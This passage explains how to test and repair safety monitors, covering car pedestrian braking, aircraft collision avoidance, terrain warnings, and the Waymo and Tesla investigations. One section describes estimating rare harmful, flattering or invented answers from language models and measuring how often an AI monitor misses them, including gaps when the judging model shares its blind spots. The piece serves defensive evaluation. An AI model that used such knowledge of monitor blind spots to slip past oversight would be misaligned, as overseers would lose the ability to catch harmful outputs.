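Neither car slowed for the dummy with reflective strips, which help human drivers recognise a moving person. The Subaru's only collision also happened in a trial with the strips, after the car had lost more than 80% of its speed. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have detected separate bright segments instead of a human shape, but they did not establish the cause.

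The table also shows why testers need to try different combinations of clothing and lighting. More light helped both cars respond to the dummy in black, but it made no difference when the dummy wore reflective strips and slightly reduced the Mazda's response to white clothing. An engineer who tested only black clothing might therefore recommend brighter crosswalks for everyone.

The Honda had earned "advanced", the second-highest grade, in IIHS's own night rating. Kidd and Spivey warn that testing with a standard dummy may encourage carmakers to design for it. They recommend that test organisations vary the dummy's clothing, which would also make it harder for a system to do well by recognising one outfit.

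The strips in this study were on black cloth, whereas road workers usually wear them on bright orange or yellow. AAA, the American motoring association, used clothes closer to real workwear in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). It tested a Honda, a Toyota, a Chevrolet and a Tesla from the 2024 and 2025 model years at 25 mph, with a dummy in either its standard clothes or a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material. In daylight, the work clothes did not worsen detection and sometimes improved it. At night, the effect ranged from better avoidance in some cars to a complete loss of detection in others.

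AAA also repeated its 2019 night test in 2025. The cars avoided the dummy in 60% of runs, up from none in 2019, but the results still depend on the car model and on what the pedestrian is wearing.

Crash records for newer cars are less encouraging than the track results. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, which analyzes data from several carmakers, links pedestrian braking to 9% fewer single-vehicle frontal crashes with people outside cars. That is well below the earlier 27%, but the newer study covers different vehicles and also counts cyclists, scooter riders and wheelchair users, so the difference doesn't show that the systems got worse. An overall figure also can't show whether they now work on unlit roads.

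### How many tests are enough

Kidd and Spivey ran each condition at most three times and stopped after two runs if the outcome was clear. The Subaru made 53 runs in 26 conditions, so nearly every condition had two runs. Two runs are weak evidence that a system has no blind spot in a condition, though they can reveal one.

Suppose the monitor's true miss rate in a condition is $m$, and testers try $n$ independent dangerous cases. The monitor catches all of them with probability $(1-m)^n$. After a test with no misses, the 95% upper bound on $m$ is the value that would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

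$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 .$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives $n \ln(1-m) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $m$, $\ln(1-m)$ is close to $-m$, so

$$m \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

By the statisticians' rule of three, if a monitor misses none of n dangerous cases, testers can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/n. A monitor that catches 300 out of 300 could therefore still miss 1% of such cases, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a miss. The approximation fails for very small tests, but the exact equation still works. For a Subaru that passed both of its test runs, it gives an upper bound of 78% on the failure rate. Engineers may have good reasons to trust the car more than two runs justify, such as knowing how its cameras work.

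A single miss raises the number of cases needed to show a miss rate below 0.1% to about 4,700, because the 95% upper bound after one miss is about $4.7/n$. Testers also can't repair the monitor, rerun the missed case and count the test as clean, because they have fitted the monitor to that case.

Random sampling finds rare dangerous cases slowly. If dangerous cases of one condition occur once in 50,000 inputs, testers would need about 150 million inputs to collect 3,000 of them, and someone would have to recognise them. Showing that a monitor misses at most 0.1% of such cases is therefore realistic only if testers can create them.

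Created cases often resemble each other, which breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose testers write 100 dangerous messages and have a language model reword each one to make 30 versions. If the monitor always either catches all 30 versions of a message or misses all 30, the 3,000 cases carry no more information than 100, and the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. If the results for versions of the same message have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for the effective number of judges on a panel gives about 1.9 independent cases for each set of 30, and the bound is about 1.5%. Adding original messages would help much more than adding rewordings.

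The test cases must also be typical of how the condition appears in real use. Testing on three thousand short, clearly written threats can't support a claim about threats that people bury in long conversations.

### Testing a rare condition more often than it occurs

A test set with many rare cases measures the miss rate in each condition well, but its overall miss count is much higher than in normal use. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each test a weight. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in use and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. The estimated number of misses per input in use is

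$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\text{miss}_i]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)} ,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\text{miss}_i]$ is 1 if the monitor misses case $i$ and 0 otherwise. An input that appears 100 times as often in the test as in use counts for one hundredth. On average the extra appearances and the smaller weight cancel exactly, as they did when reviewers of unflagged conversations scaled up their samples.

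Take a dangerous kind of document that makes up 1 in 100,000 inputs in use. Testers run 1,000 tests, of which half contain such a document and half are other inputs in their usual proportions. The monitor misses 25 of the 500 documents and nothing else. Each of these misses has the weight

$$\frac{p}{q} = \frac{1/100{,}000}{1/2} = \frac{1}{50{,}000} ,$$

and the estimate is

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times 25 \times \frac{1}{50{,}000} = \frac{5}{10{,}000{,}000} .$$

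The monitor misses 5% of these documents, which make up 1 in 100,000 inputs, so it would miss about 5 of them in every 10 million inputs. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.3 to 7.3 in 10 million. With random sampling, testers would need about 50 million inputs to see 25 such misses.

That estimate covers only this kind of document, because oversampling one condition gives a precise answer about that condition but very little information about the rest. The 500 other tests produced no misses, but by the rule of three, up to 0.6% of other inputs could still be misses, which is 12,000 times the estimate.

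The estimate also depends on choosing a good test distribution. Suppose that half of the dangerous documents in use are scanned pages, and that the monitor misses every scanned page. If only 1 in 1,000 of the documents that the testers write is a scan, there is a 61% chance that their 500 documents include none. In that case, they would report a miss rate of about 5% with a narrow confidence interval, although the true rate is over 50%. If their method can't produce scans at all, running more tests won't reveal the error.

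Even with the right weights, a scanned page would count 1,000 times as much as another document, so the estimate would depend on whether the sample happened to include one. Testers can check whether a few cases carry most of the total weight, but this check can't detect the problem if those cases are missing from the sample.

Errors in $p$ also make the estimate of missed documents wrong. If the documents really occur once in 20,000 inputs, the monitor misses five times as many as the testers calculated. The testers can estimate $p$ only from real traffic, so they still need the random log reviews.

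Engineers can use early test results to choose later tests. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the Norwegian certification company DNV, describes a way to do this for vehicles and robots. DNV uses a statistical model to estimate where safe behaviour turns into failure. The model selects new tests near that boundary, where a small change in distance or speed can decide the outcome, and is updated with each result.

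The testers then concentrate on the region that looks dangerous, but draw part of the sample from ordinary conditions in case the model is wrong about where failures occur. Finally, they apply the weights and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. In simulations of a car with adaptive cruise control and of a small drone, this gave tighter bounds than random testing. DNV acknowledges that the bound holds only if the simulator is realistic and the assumed frequencies are right.

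### Searching crash records and simulations

All of these calculations start with a condition that someone has named, but large crash databases can suggest conditions that nobody thought to test. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) draws on 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 US states. PARTS is a partnership between carmakers and the regulator NHTSA, so it can link each crashed car to the carmaker's record of its equipment.

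The analysis examines how the share of crashed cars with a safety system varies across conditions. Suppose half of all cars have pedestrian braking and it prevents 30% of pedestrian crashes. Cars with the system should then make up about 41% of those that hit pedestrians, because $0.7/(0.7+1) = 0.41$. In a condition where the system prevents no crashes, they should make up 50%. A high share in one condition therefore suggests a blind spot there.

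PARTS found a high share in crashes with people aged 15 to 19 who were on foot, on bicycles or on other small personal vehicles. IIHS's standard test uses a child dummy and an adult dummy, so teenagers may be a gap in its coverage. For emergency braking behind other cars, the share was high on curved roads, on wintry surfaces and among older drivers.

These results suggest where to test, but they don't measure miss rates. The researchers did not know whether the system was switched on or working at the time of each crash, and they did not account for improvements over the nine model years. Cars with the system may also be driven more often near teenagers. Comparing dozens of groups will also turn up a few that stand out by chance. A sensible next step would be a track test with a teenage-sized dummy, or one on a bicycle or scooter.

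In a simulator, testers can search for failures directly. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched for near mid-air collisions in simulations of prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xa. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. This is almost always possible in a simulator if a pilot does something extreme enough at the last moment, so the researchers looked for the most probable sequence of events that leads to one.

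The search works as follows:

1. The simulator places two aircraft on courses that could lead to a near collision, based on a statistical model of US radar data.
2. It moves them forward one second at a time. At each step, the search program chooses a random disturbance, in this case how each pilot climbs, descends, turns or changes speed when no advisory is active. The collision-avoidance software reacts as it would in flight, and the simulated pilots follow its orders after a delay.
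3. When the run ends, the program scores it. Improbable disturbances lower the score, a near collision adds a large bonus, and a run without one loses points in proportion to the closest distance between the aircraft.
4. The program uses the scores to choose the next run. It usually returns to openings that scored well and varies what follows, but it also tries openings that it has rarely explored.
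5. After 2,000 runs, it returns the best one, which engineers can replay exactly.

For a run with disturbances $x_t$ in situations $s_t$, the total score is

$$G = \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t) + \begin{cases} R & \text{if there is a near collision} \\ -d & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $R$ is the bonus and $d$ the closest distance. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so three disturbances with a probability of 1 in 10 each lower the score as much as a single one of 1 in 1,000. The distance penalty tells the program that a run with a gap of 600 feet was more promising than one with a gap of two miles, even though both were safe. Without that information, it would have no direction to follow until it first stumbled on a near collision.

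The search found a near collision from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. These rates don't estimate the risk of an accident, because the starting positions were already dangerous and the program chose the worst plausible behaviour. Random simulation found no near collisions in two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time.

Several of the two-aircraft failures depended on timing. In one, an aircraft received an order to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilot took to react. The pilot, now below the other aircraft, climbed towards it, and a later order to reverse came too late. In many of these cases, as in the Washington control tower, the monitor raised an alert, so those cases aren't misses.

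With three aircraft, the search found a problem in how the units coordinate. Each pair agrees on which aircraft should climb and which should descend. Normally, an aircraft that receives conflicting messages stays level while the other two go above and below it. In rare cases all three receive conflicting messages, and the software gives them the same vertical speed, so they keep approaching one another without separating vertically. The ACAS X team already knew about this weakness and was working on it, so finding it was a useful check that the method can detect a real design problem without knowledge of the software's internals.

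Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS II side by side to find encounters in which only one of them failed. They kept the ten best runs from each of 2,700 starting positions. They found 28 near collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with TCAS II, from 10 starting positions. A second search found 39 that happened with TCAS II but not with ACAS X, from 22 starting positions. ACAS X was safer overall, but it tends to alert later, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. The same kind of search could check any software update for new failures.

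This kind of search explores only what the simulator can vary. In these experiments, the sensors had no noise and the pilots followed every order after a fixed delay, so the search could not have found a collision caused by an altimeter that read 100 feet low, as the Black Hawk's did near Washington, or by a pilot who was watching the wrong aircraft. When the search found no near collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or it had missed one.

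Flight tests can correct some errors in the simulator. According to Katz and colleagues, developers first fly scripted encounters in controlled airspace, partly to check the simulation tools. They then try the system in real operations, which took nine months for ACAS Xa. Ordinary flights provide good evidence about nuisance alerts but almost none about missed alerts, because they include so few near collisions.

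None of these searches shows how much remains unfound. The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough answer if testers have a random sample of failures from real use. Suppose reviewers sort 40 misses by condition and find 10 conditions that appear only once. The chance that the next miss comes from a condition not yet on the list is then about 10 in 40, or 25%. The estimate comes from treating each miss in turn as the new one. For 10 of the 40, the condition doesn't appear among the other 39. The estimate doesn't work on failures from a targeted search, because the choice of target affects which conditions turn up. It also changes if reviewers define the conditions more broadly or narrowly.

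### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Testing a language model is harder in one respect, because the model chooses each token at random from a range of likely ones and so can answer the same request differently each time. A request that gets a safe answer in one test may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five fairly small models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took one answer to each, made up of the most probable tokens, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when they sampled 10,000 answers to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on this measure, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

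Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so they used importance sampling. Their test distribution $q$ is an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. To make it, they compare the model's internal states on safe and unsafe examples and add the average difference to its states as it writes. For each answer $x$ to a request $c$, they calculate how probable it was under the original model and under the altered copy, and weight it by the ratio. With $h(x)$ equal to 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimated probability of harm is

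$$\hat Q(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i \mid c)}{q(x_i \mid c)}\,h(x_i) .$$

The copy has to stay close to the original. If it is altered too much, it writes harmful answers that the original would almost never give, and the estimate depends on a few answers with large weights. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the copy with the original model or switch back to the original partway through an answer. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

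The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It also worked for two faults that arise in everyday use, flattery of the user's opinions and invented facts, and reduced the number of answers needed most for flattery, the rarer fault. However, the tests used 20 harmless but leading prompts for each fault, not a sample of what people really ask.

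Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated chance of a harmful answer. Another model reworded 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, keeping the meaning. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewording. A test that uses one wording per request can therefore misjudge the risk by several orders of magnitude, even if it samples many answers.

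Angell and colleagues also predicted the worst case on new requests. If a share $s$ of requests has a harm probability above some limit, the chance that at least one of $n$ new requests exceeds it is

$$1-(1-s)^n .$$

For a share of 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 requests, that chance is about 63%. They estimated the shares from 30% of the reworded requests and accurately predicted the worst case among the rest. This is a fairly easy test if they split the rewordings at random, as their description suggests, because nearly every original request would then have versions in both parts. Predicting the worst case on entirely new topics would be harder.

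The main weakness is that another AI model, the judge, decides which answers are harmful. As in reviews of unflagged conversations, a few harmless answers wrongly marked as harmful can outnumber the rare real ones. Dangerous answers that the judge doesn't recognise are left out of the estimate. The comparison with ordinary sampling can't reveal either problem, because both methods use the same judge. People would need to check a sample of its decisions, especially on the answers with the largest weights.

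The smallest estimates are also unconfirmed. If none of 10,000 ordinary answers is harmful, the rule of three only puts the probability below 3 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues left requests with no harmful answers in the sample out of the comparison. A figure like 1 in 8 million therefore depends on the weights being right at probabilities far below those the researchers could check. Testers also need access to the model's internals, which outsiders usually lack for commercial models.

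This method tests the monitored model, not its monitor. Angell and colleagues mention only briefly that it could help evaluate safeguards. But it produces what a monitor's testers lack, a supply of rare harmful answers with a known weight for each. Testers could run the monitor on those answers and record $a_i = 1$ if it raises an alert and 0 if it stays silent. For a given request, the estimated miss rate is then

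$$\hat m = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,h(x_i)\,(1-a_i)}{\sum_i w_i\,h(x_i)} , \qquad w_i = \frac{p(x_i \mid c)}{q(x_i \mid c)} .$$

The weights could change the result a great deal. Suppose the altered copy writes 200 harmful answers and the monitor misses 20, an unweighted miss rate of 10%. If those 20 are mild, natural-sounding answers that the original model is more likely to give, they might carry 40% of the total weight, and the estimated miss rate in use would be 40%. Without the weights, testers would mostly measure how well the monitor recognises blatant answers that the original model hardly ever writes.

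The judge must not share the monitor's weaknesses, or the totals will leave out answers that both miss. If the monitor is an activation probe, testers should run the finished text through the original model before applying the probe, because altering the model changes the internal states that the probe reads.

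## Targeted fixes in aircraft and cars

Once investigators know why a monitor missed a danger, engineers can choose a repair that acts on that cause. They have five main options.

| Repair | Cause it suits | Usual drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A new sensor or new stored data | The information never reached the monitor | Refitting a fleet takes years, and the new data can contain errors |
| A special rule | The monitor has the information but its logic handles the case badly | The rule may fit the last accident too closely or clash with other rules |
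| More training examples | The classifier learned from too few cases of this kind | Retraining can change results on other cases |
| A changed threshold | The scores are good, but the threshold suits typical traffic | More false alarms |
| Keeping the system out of the condition | Any cause, even an unknown one | Lost service, and no evidence about whether other repairs work |

Two of these repairs have long been used in aviation, where engineers added a special rule to TCAS II and a stored map to terrain warning systems.

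### The TCAS II reversal rule

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet and carried TCAS II version 7.0. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS II issued an instruction to climb to the Tupolev crew and an instruction to descend to the Boeing crew. The Boeing pilots followed TCAS II and the Tupolev pilots followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided a little over half a minute after the first instructions.

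TCAS II had the information it needed, because each aircraft's transponder replies showed that it was descending. Version 7.0 could reverse an order during an encounter, but it failed to do so when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in height. Two aircraft descending at similar rates can stay within that range until they collide.

A similar collision had nearly happened in Japan in January 2001. A controller gave one Japan Airlines jet an instruction meant for another, and both descended towards each other near Yaizu. One captain saw the other jet and avoided it with a manoeuvre so violent that about 100 people were injured. European engineers had proposed a change to the reversal logic before the Überlingen collision, but it was not yet in service.

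Version 7.1 of TCAS II added a check on whether each aircraft is doing what the system ordered. In an encounter like the one at Überlingen, it works as follows:

1. The software compares each aircraft's vertical movement with its order and finds that one aircraft is moving the wrong way.
2. If the two aircraft are still converging, it reverses the order to the crew that is complying. The Boeing pilots would have heard an order to climb.
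3. The order to the other crew changes to match. The Tupolev pilots would have received an order to descend, which they were already doing.

The new version also reverses an order when the other aircraft has no TCAS II and happens to move in the same direction. In a second change, the designers replaced the confusing alert "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", because some pilots had responded to the old alert by climbing or descending faster when they were supposed to do so more slowly.

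The evidence for the reversal rule comes mostly from simulation. When the German investigation replayed the collision using a proposed version of the change, the software reversed the orders in time, provided the Boeing crew obeyed. EUROCONTROL modelled the risk across European airspace and estimated that version 7.1 would cut it from about one mid-air collision every three years to about a quarter of that rate.

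Accident records can't confirm that figure. No two airliners have collided over Europe since Überlingen, but more than 13 years of that period came before the December 2015 deadline for European operators to update existing aircraft. At one collision every three years, about four should have happened before the deadline. The estimate was therefore probably too high, or other changes had already reduced the risk. For example, after Überlingen, aviation authorities made it much clearer that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even when a controller tells them otherwise.

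A special rule was still the right kind of repair here because the monitor already received the necessary information, engineers could identify the faulty condition, and a replay showed that changing it altered the outcome. A new reversal rule can also do harm if it reverses an order that was working, so it needs the same check on ordinary encounters as a lower inhibit altitude would.

### From looking down to looking ahead

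For decades, one of the deadliest kinds of airline accident was a crew flying a working aircraft into the ground or a mountain without realising it. In the 1970s, the FAA began to require ground-proximity warning systems on large airliners. These systems use a radio altimeter to measure the aircraft's height above the ground directly below, and warn the crew if that height is too small or shrinking too fast.

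A system that looks only downward can't detect a mountain ahead. Suppose an aircraft flies level at 250 knots (about 422 feet per second), 2,000 feet above a valley floor. If the ground starts to rise at 10 degrees, the clearance shrinks by 74 feet per second, and the crew has about 27 seconds from the foot of the slope until impact. If it rises at 45 degrees, the clearance shrinks by 422 feet per second, and they have less than 5 seconds. No threshold on the radio altimeter can give an earlier warning of the steep slope, because the ground below the aircraft is flat until the slope begins.

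The older system also had a gap near airports. Aircraft have to approach the ground to land, so the designers silenced some warnings when the wheels and flaps were down. A crew descending at an ordinary rate towards a point several miles short of the runway could therefore get no warning.

In December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 turned off its route in the dark near Cali, Colombia, and hit a mountain. The ground-proximity warning came about 12 seconds before impact. The pilots applied power and pulled up but left the speed brakes extended, and 159 of the 163 people on board died.

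Engineers closed both gaps with stored data. The newer systems, called terrain awareness and warning systems, combine the aircraft's position with a digital map of terrain and runways. The software compares the projected flight path with the map and typically gives a caution about 60 seconds before a predicted impact and an order to pull up at about 30 seconds. It also computes a minimum safe height based on the distance to the nearest runway and warns the crew if the aircraft is below it, even if the aircraft is ready to land.

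In 2000, the FAA adopted a rule requiring this equipment on turbine aeroplanes with six or more passenger seats, and gave operators until 2005 to refit existing ones. In support of the rule, it cited a review of 44 past crashes by the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre. The center judged that the older system could have prevented about 75% of them and the newer one about 95%. These estimates assume that the crews would have reacted correctly. The review covered only flights that ended in a crash, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

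Crashes of this kind became much rarer after airlines adopted the new systems. Satellite navigation, cockpit map displays and better landing procedures spread during the same years, so the decline can't all be attributed to the systems. But the physical argument that they helped is strong, because they can detect a steep mountain long before an aircraft reaches it and the old equipment could not.

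Terrain warning systems do not prevent every crash. In 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight hit Mount Salak in Indonesia, killing all 45 people on board. Its terrain system had warned the crew 38 seconds before impact, but the captain apparently took the warnings for a database fault and switched the system off. In 2013, a UPS cargo aircraft crashed short of the runway in Birmingham, Alabama. The NTSB found that newer software for its terrain system would have raised an alert 6.5 seconds earlier, but could not determine whether the crew would then have avoided the crash.

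The stored map works so well partly because mountains don't move, and surveyors can map all the terrain along a route before anyone flies it. Nobody can list in advance every vehicle that will stop in a motorway lane.

### When a quiet period is evidence

Owners of safety monitors often announce that a repair worked because no incident has happened since. The strength of that evidence depends on how many incidents they would have expected at the old rate over the same amount of use.

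Let $\lambda$ be the old number of incidents per encounter with the rare condition, and let $E$ be the number of encounters since the repair. If nothing had changed, the expected number of incidents would be $\mu = \lambda E$. If incidents happen independently, the probability of seeing none is

$$P(0) = e^{-\mu} .$$

If a fix changed nothing, the probability of seeing zero incidents falls to 5% when $\mu$, the number expected at the old rate, reaches about 3. The rule of three in testing has the same basis. Zero incidents is therefore evidence of change at the 5% level only if about three or more were expected. If the fault used to cause one incident a year, that takes about three years without an incident, compared with about three days if it caused one a day.

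Incidents after a repair don't prove that it had no effect, but they raise the number that the old rate must have predicted.

| Incidents since the repair | Number the old rate must predict for evidence at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 7.8 |

These numbers assume that the old rate is known exactly. Usually it comes from a handful of incidents. If $x$ incidents happened in $E_0$ encounters before the repair, and none in $E_1$ encounters after it, the probability of such a lopsided result by chance is

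$$\left(\frac{E_0}{E_0+E_1}\right)^{x} .$$

If a fix had no effect and exposure was equal before and after it, the chance that three incidents would all occur before the fix is one in eight, so three incidents followed by none is weak evidence that the fix worked. With five incidents, the chance falls to about 3%.

A convincing drop in the incident rate may still be small. If no incidents occur after a change, the 95% upper bound on the new rate is $3/\mu$ times the old rate, where $\mu$ is the number of incidents expected over the same period at the old rate. When $\mu$ is 3, the bound equals the old rate, so the rate may not have improved. When $\mu$ is 30, the new rate is probably below a tenth of the old.

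The incident rate can also appear to fall after a repair that does nothing, because engineers tend to repair a system just after an unlucky run of incidents, when the recorded rate is higher than the true one. Publicity has the opposite effect, since people who have read about a fault look for it and report more cases.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo, an Alphabet company, runs driverless taxis. Its software must detect when a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and keep the car still until the signals end. The safety monitor here is part of the driving software.

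On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and down its left side, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025), based on a single media report of the incident. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the regulator thought there had probably been other such cases.

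The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of 19 cases since the start of the school year in which Waymo vehicles did not stop for school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). In one of them, a student who had just walked in front of the car was still crossing the road. Atlanta's public schools knew of six cases, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

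Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to the interaction between two features. The software had long contained a rule against blocking priority vehicles, such as public and school buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on to clear the path. The older rule had not caused this problem until then, so a test of either feature alone could easily have missed it.

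Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while examining a rise in such events. They changed the software so that staying still for a school bus takes priority over getting out of the way, and installed the update in stages between 5 and 17 November. The company formally recalled 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, when all of them already had the new software. It reported no collisions.

Five of the 19 violations in Austin came after Waymo assured the school district on 5 November that updates were in place, according to a letter from the district quoted by School Bus Fleet. Waymo didn't finish installing the software until 17 November, so those five violations don't show whether it worked. CBS News reports that the district had issued a 20th citation by 1 December.

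Waymo's figures suggest that the cars had more than one problem. The recall report links 12 citations to the priority-vehicle rule, all from 25 September to 14 November. That leaves at least eight of the district's 20 citations that Waymo had not attributed to the rule when it filed the report. Repairing the rule correctly would not have prevented violations with other causes.

An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an empty Waymo car that came upon a school bus on a street in Austin just before 8 a.m. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

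Waymo had in effect used a worker as a second monitor behind the software, and the worker's check failed. Making the software more likely to keep the car stopped would help only if it also overrode the worker's answer. The worker may have seen a poor picture, misread a good one or answered too quickly, and each of these problems needs a different fix. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Human drivers at the scene did no better. Three cars passed the bus before the question was sent, another passed before the worker answered, and one more passed behind the Waymo car.

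In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the software remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". A recall query is not a finding that the remedy failed. NHTSA still has to establish what caused the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026).

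### What the Waymo figures can support

The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025) gives the best published estimate of the old rate, an average of 1.5 violations a week in Austin up to 20 November 2025. At that rate, three violations would take two school weeks.

The first two weeks after the remedy could not show whether it worked. They included Thanksgiving, so even at the old rate there would have been only one to three expected violations, and the district reported about one. If three were expected, one or none would still occur by chance about 20% of the time.

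The early evidence is a little better for the narrower problem that Waymo diagnosed. Twelve citations in about seven weeks is roughly 1.7 a week. At that rate, about four citations of this type would be expected in the little over two school weeks between 17 November and the recall report of 10 December. Waymo reported none. This is modest evidence that the update stopped the behaviour it targeted, but Waymo itself decided which citations were of this type, and some recent ones may not have reached it yet.

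The claim of no citations since March covers a much longer period, roughly 20 school weeks excluding the summer holiday. At 1.5 citations a week, Austin alone would have produced about 30, and zero would be almost impossible by chance. If everything else had stayed the same, the new rate would probably be below a tenth of the old one.

But that comparison isn't evidence that the November remedy worked, because incidents continued into 2026. If the problem did largely end in March, the cause was probably a later change by Waymo, such as its instructions to remote workers or further software updates. The company has described these changes only as significant improvements.

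NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the remedy is also easy to misread, because the count may cover more school weeks after the remedy than before it. If the count runs from the start of the 2025 school year to early November 2026, it covers about 13 school weeks before the remedy was complete and about 35 after. If the incidents were split equally between the two periods, the later weekly rate would be 13/35, or 37%, of the earlier one. A small majority after the remedy could therefore mean that the rate fell a lot, while a very large majority would mean that it fell little or not at all. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the regulator's filing, reports that NHTSA marked the total as confidential, so outsiders can't tell how large the majority was.

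Weeks are a crude measure of exposure in any case. To judge the remedy properly, an analyst would need the following figures for each city and software version:

- how many times a Waymo car met a stopped school bus with active signals
- how many of those times the car passed the bus, whether or not anyone issued a citation
- how often the car asked a remote worker for help, and how often the answer was wrong
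- how many buses had cameras that could record a violation, and whether the district or police changed how they issue citations

The number of encounters with school buses is the most important figure, but NHTSA's public documents give only total mileage. The two million miles a week include driving at night and in summer, when a car may never meet a school bus. If Waymo's fleet in Austin had doubled, the same number of violations would mean that the failure rate per encounter had halved. If the company had routed its cars away from school buses, citations would stop even if the software were no better.

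The company told KSAT that the November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Checking that claim would require the same figures, as well as the number of encounters and violations for human drivers.

### Tesla's warning for poor camera visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes, but the driver must keep watching the road. It relies only on cameras, and sun glare, fog or dust can obscure their view. When Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in 2021, it added a monitor that is supposed to detect poor visibility and warn the driver to take over.

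NHTSA began investigating this monitor in October 2024 after reports of four crashes, and had identified nine by March 2026, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in which FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The monitor and the driving software depend on the same cameras, so the monitor also has difficulty in the conditions where the driver most needs a warning.

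Tesla started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. According to the company's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is weaker than claiming the update would have prevented them, because a slightly earlier alert might affect a crash without giving the driver enough time to avoid it.

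Even on the most favourable reading, the update would have left six of the nine crashes unchanged. Nine crashes are also too few to establish the update's general effect. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share affected would run from about 7% to 70%, and the sample was not random. Tesla told the regulator that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly.

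In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage that can precede a recall, covering about 3.2 million vehicles. In the opening document, the agency extended its concern to the updated monitor. It still did not know when Tesla had installed the update or on which cars. The investigation remained open in July 2026, when NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 12 August to answer a long list of questions.

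Many of those questions concern the choice between adding training examples and changing the threshold. NHTSA asked how many cases of fog, glare and airborne dust the training and test data contained, to find out whether the monitor had enough examples to learn from. It asked for the cut-off points and the counts of hits, misses and false alarms to judge the threshold, along with the dates of and reasons for any adjustments. It also asked about every update since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether the change had increased misses. Without those numbers, nobody outside Tesla can tell whether more examples or a different threshold improved the monitor, or whether fewer false alarms came with more misses.

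In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Drivers may overlook the new version more easily, so the regulator asked for any tests of how the change affected them.

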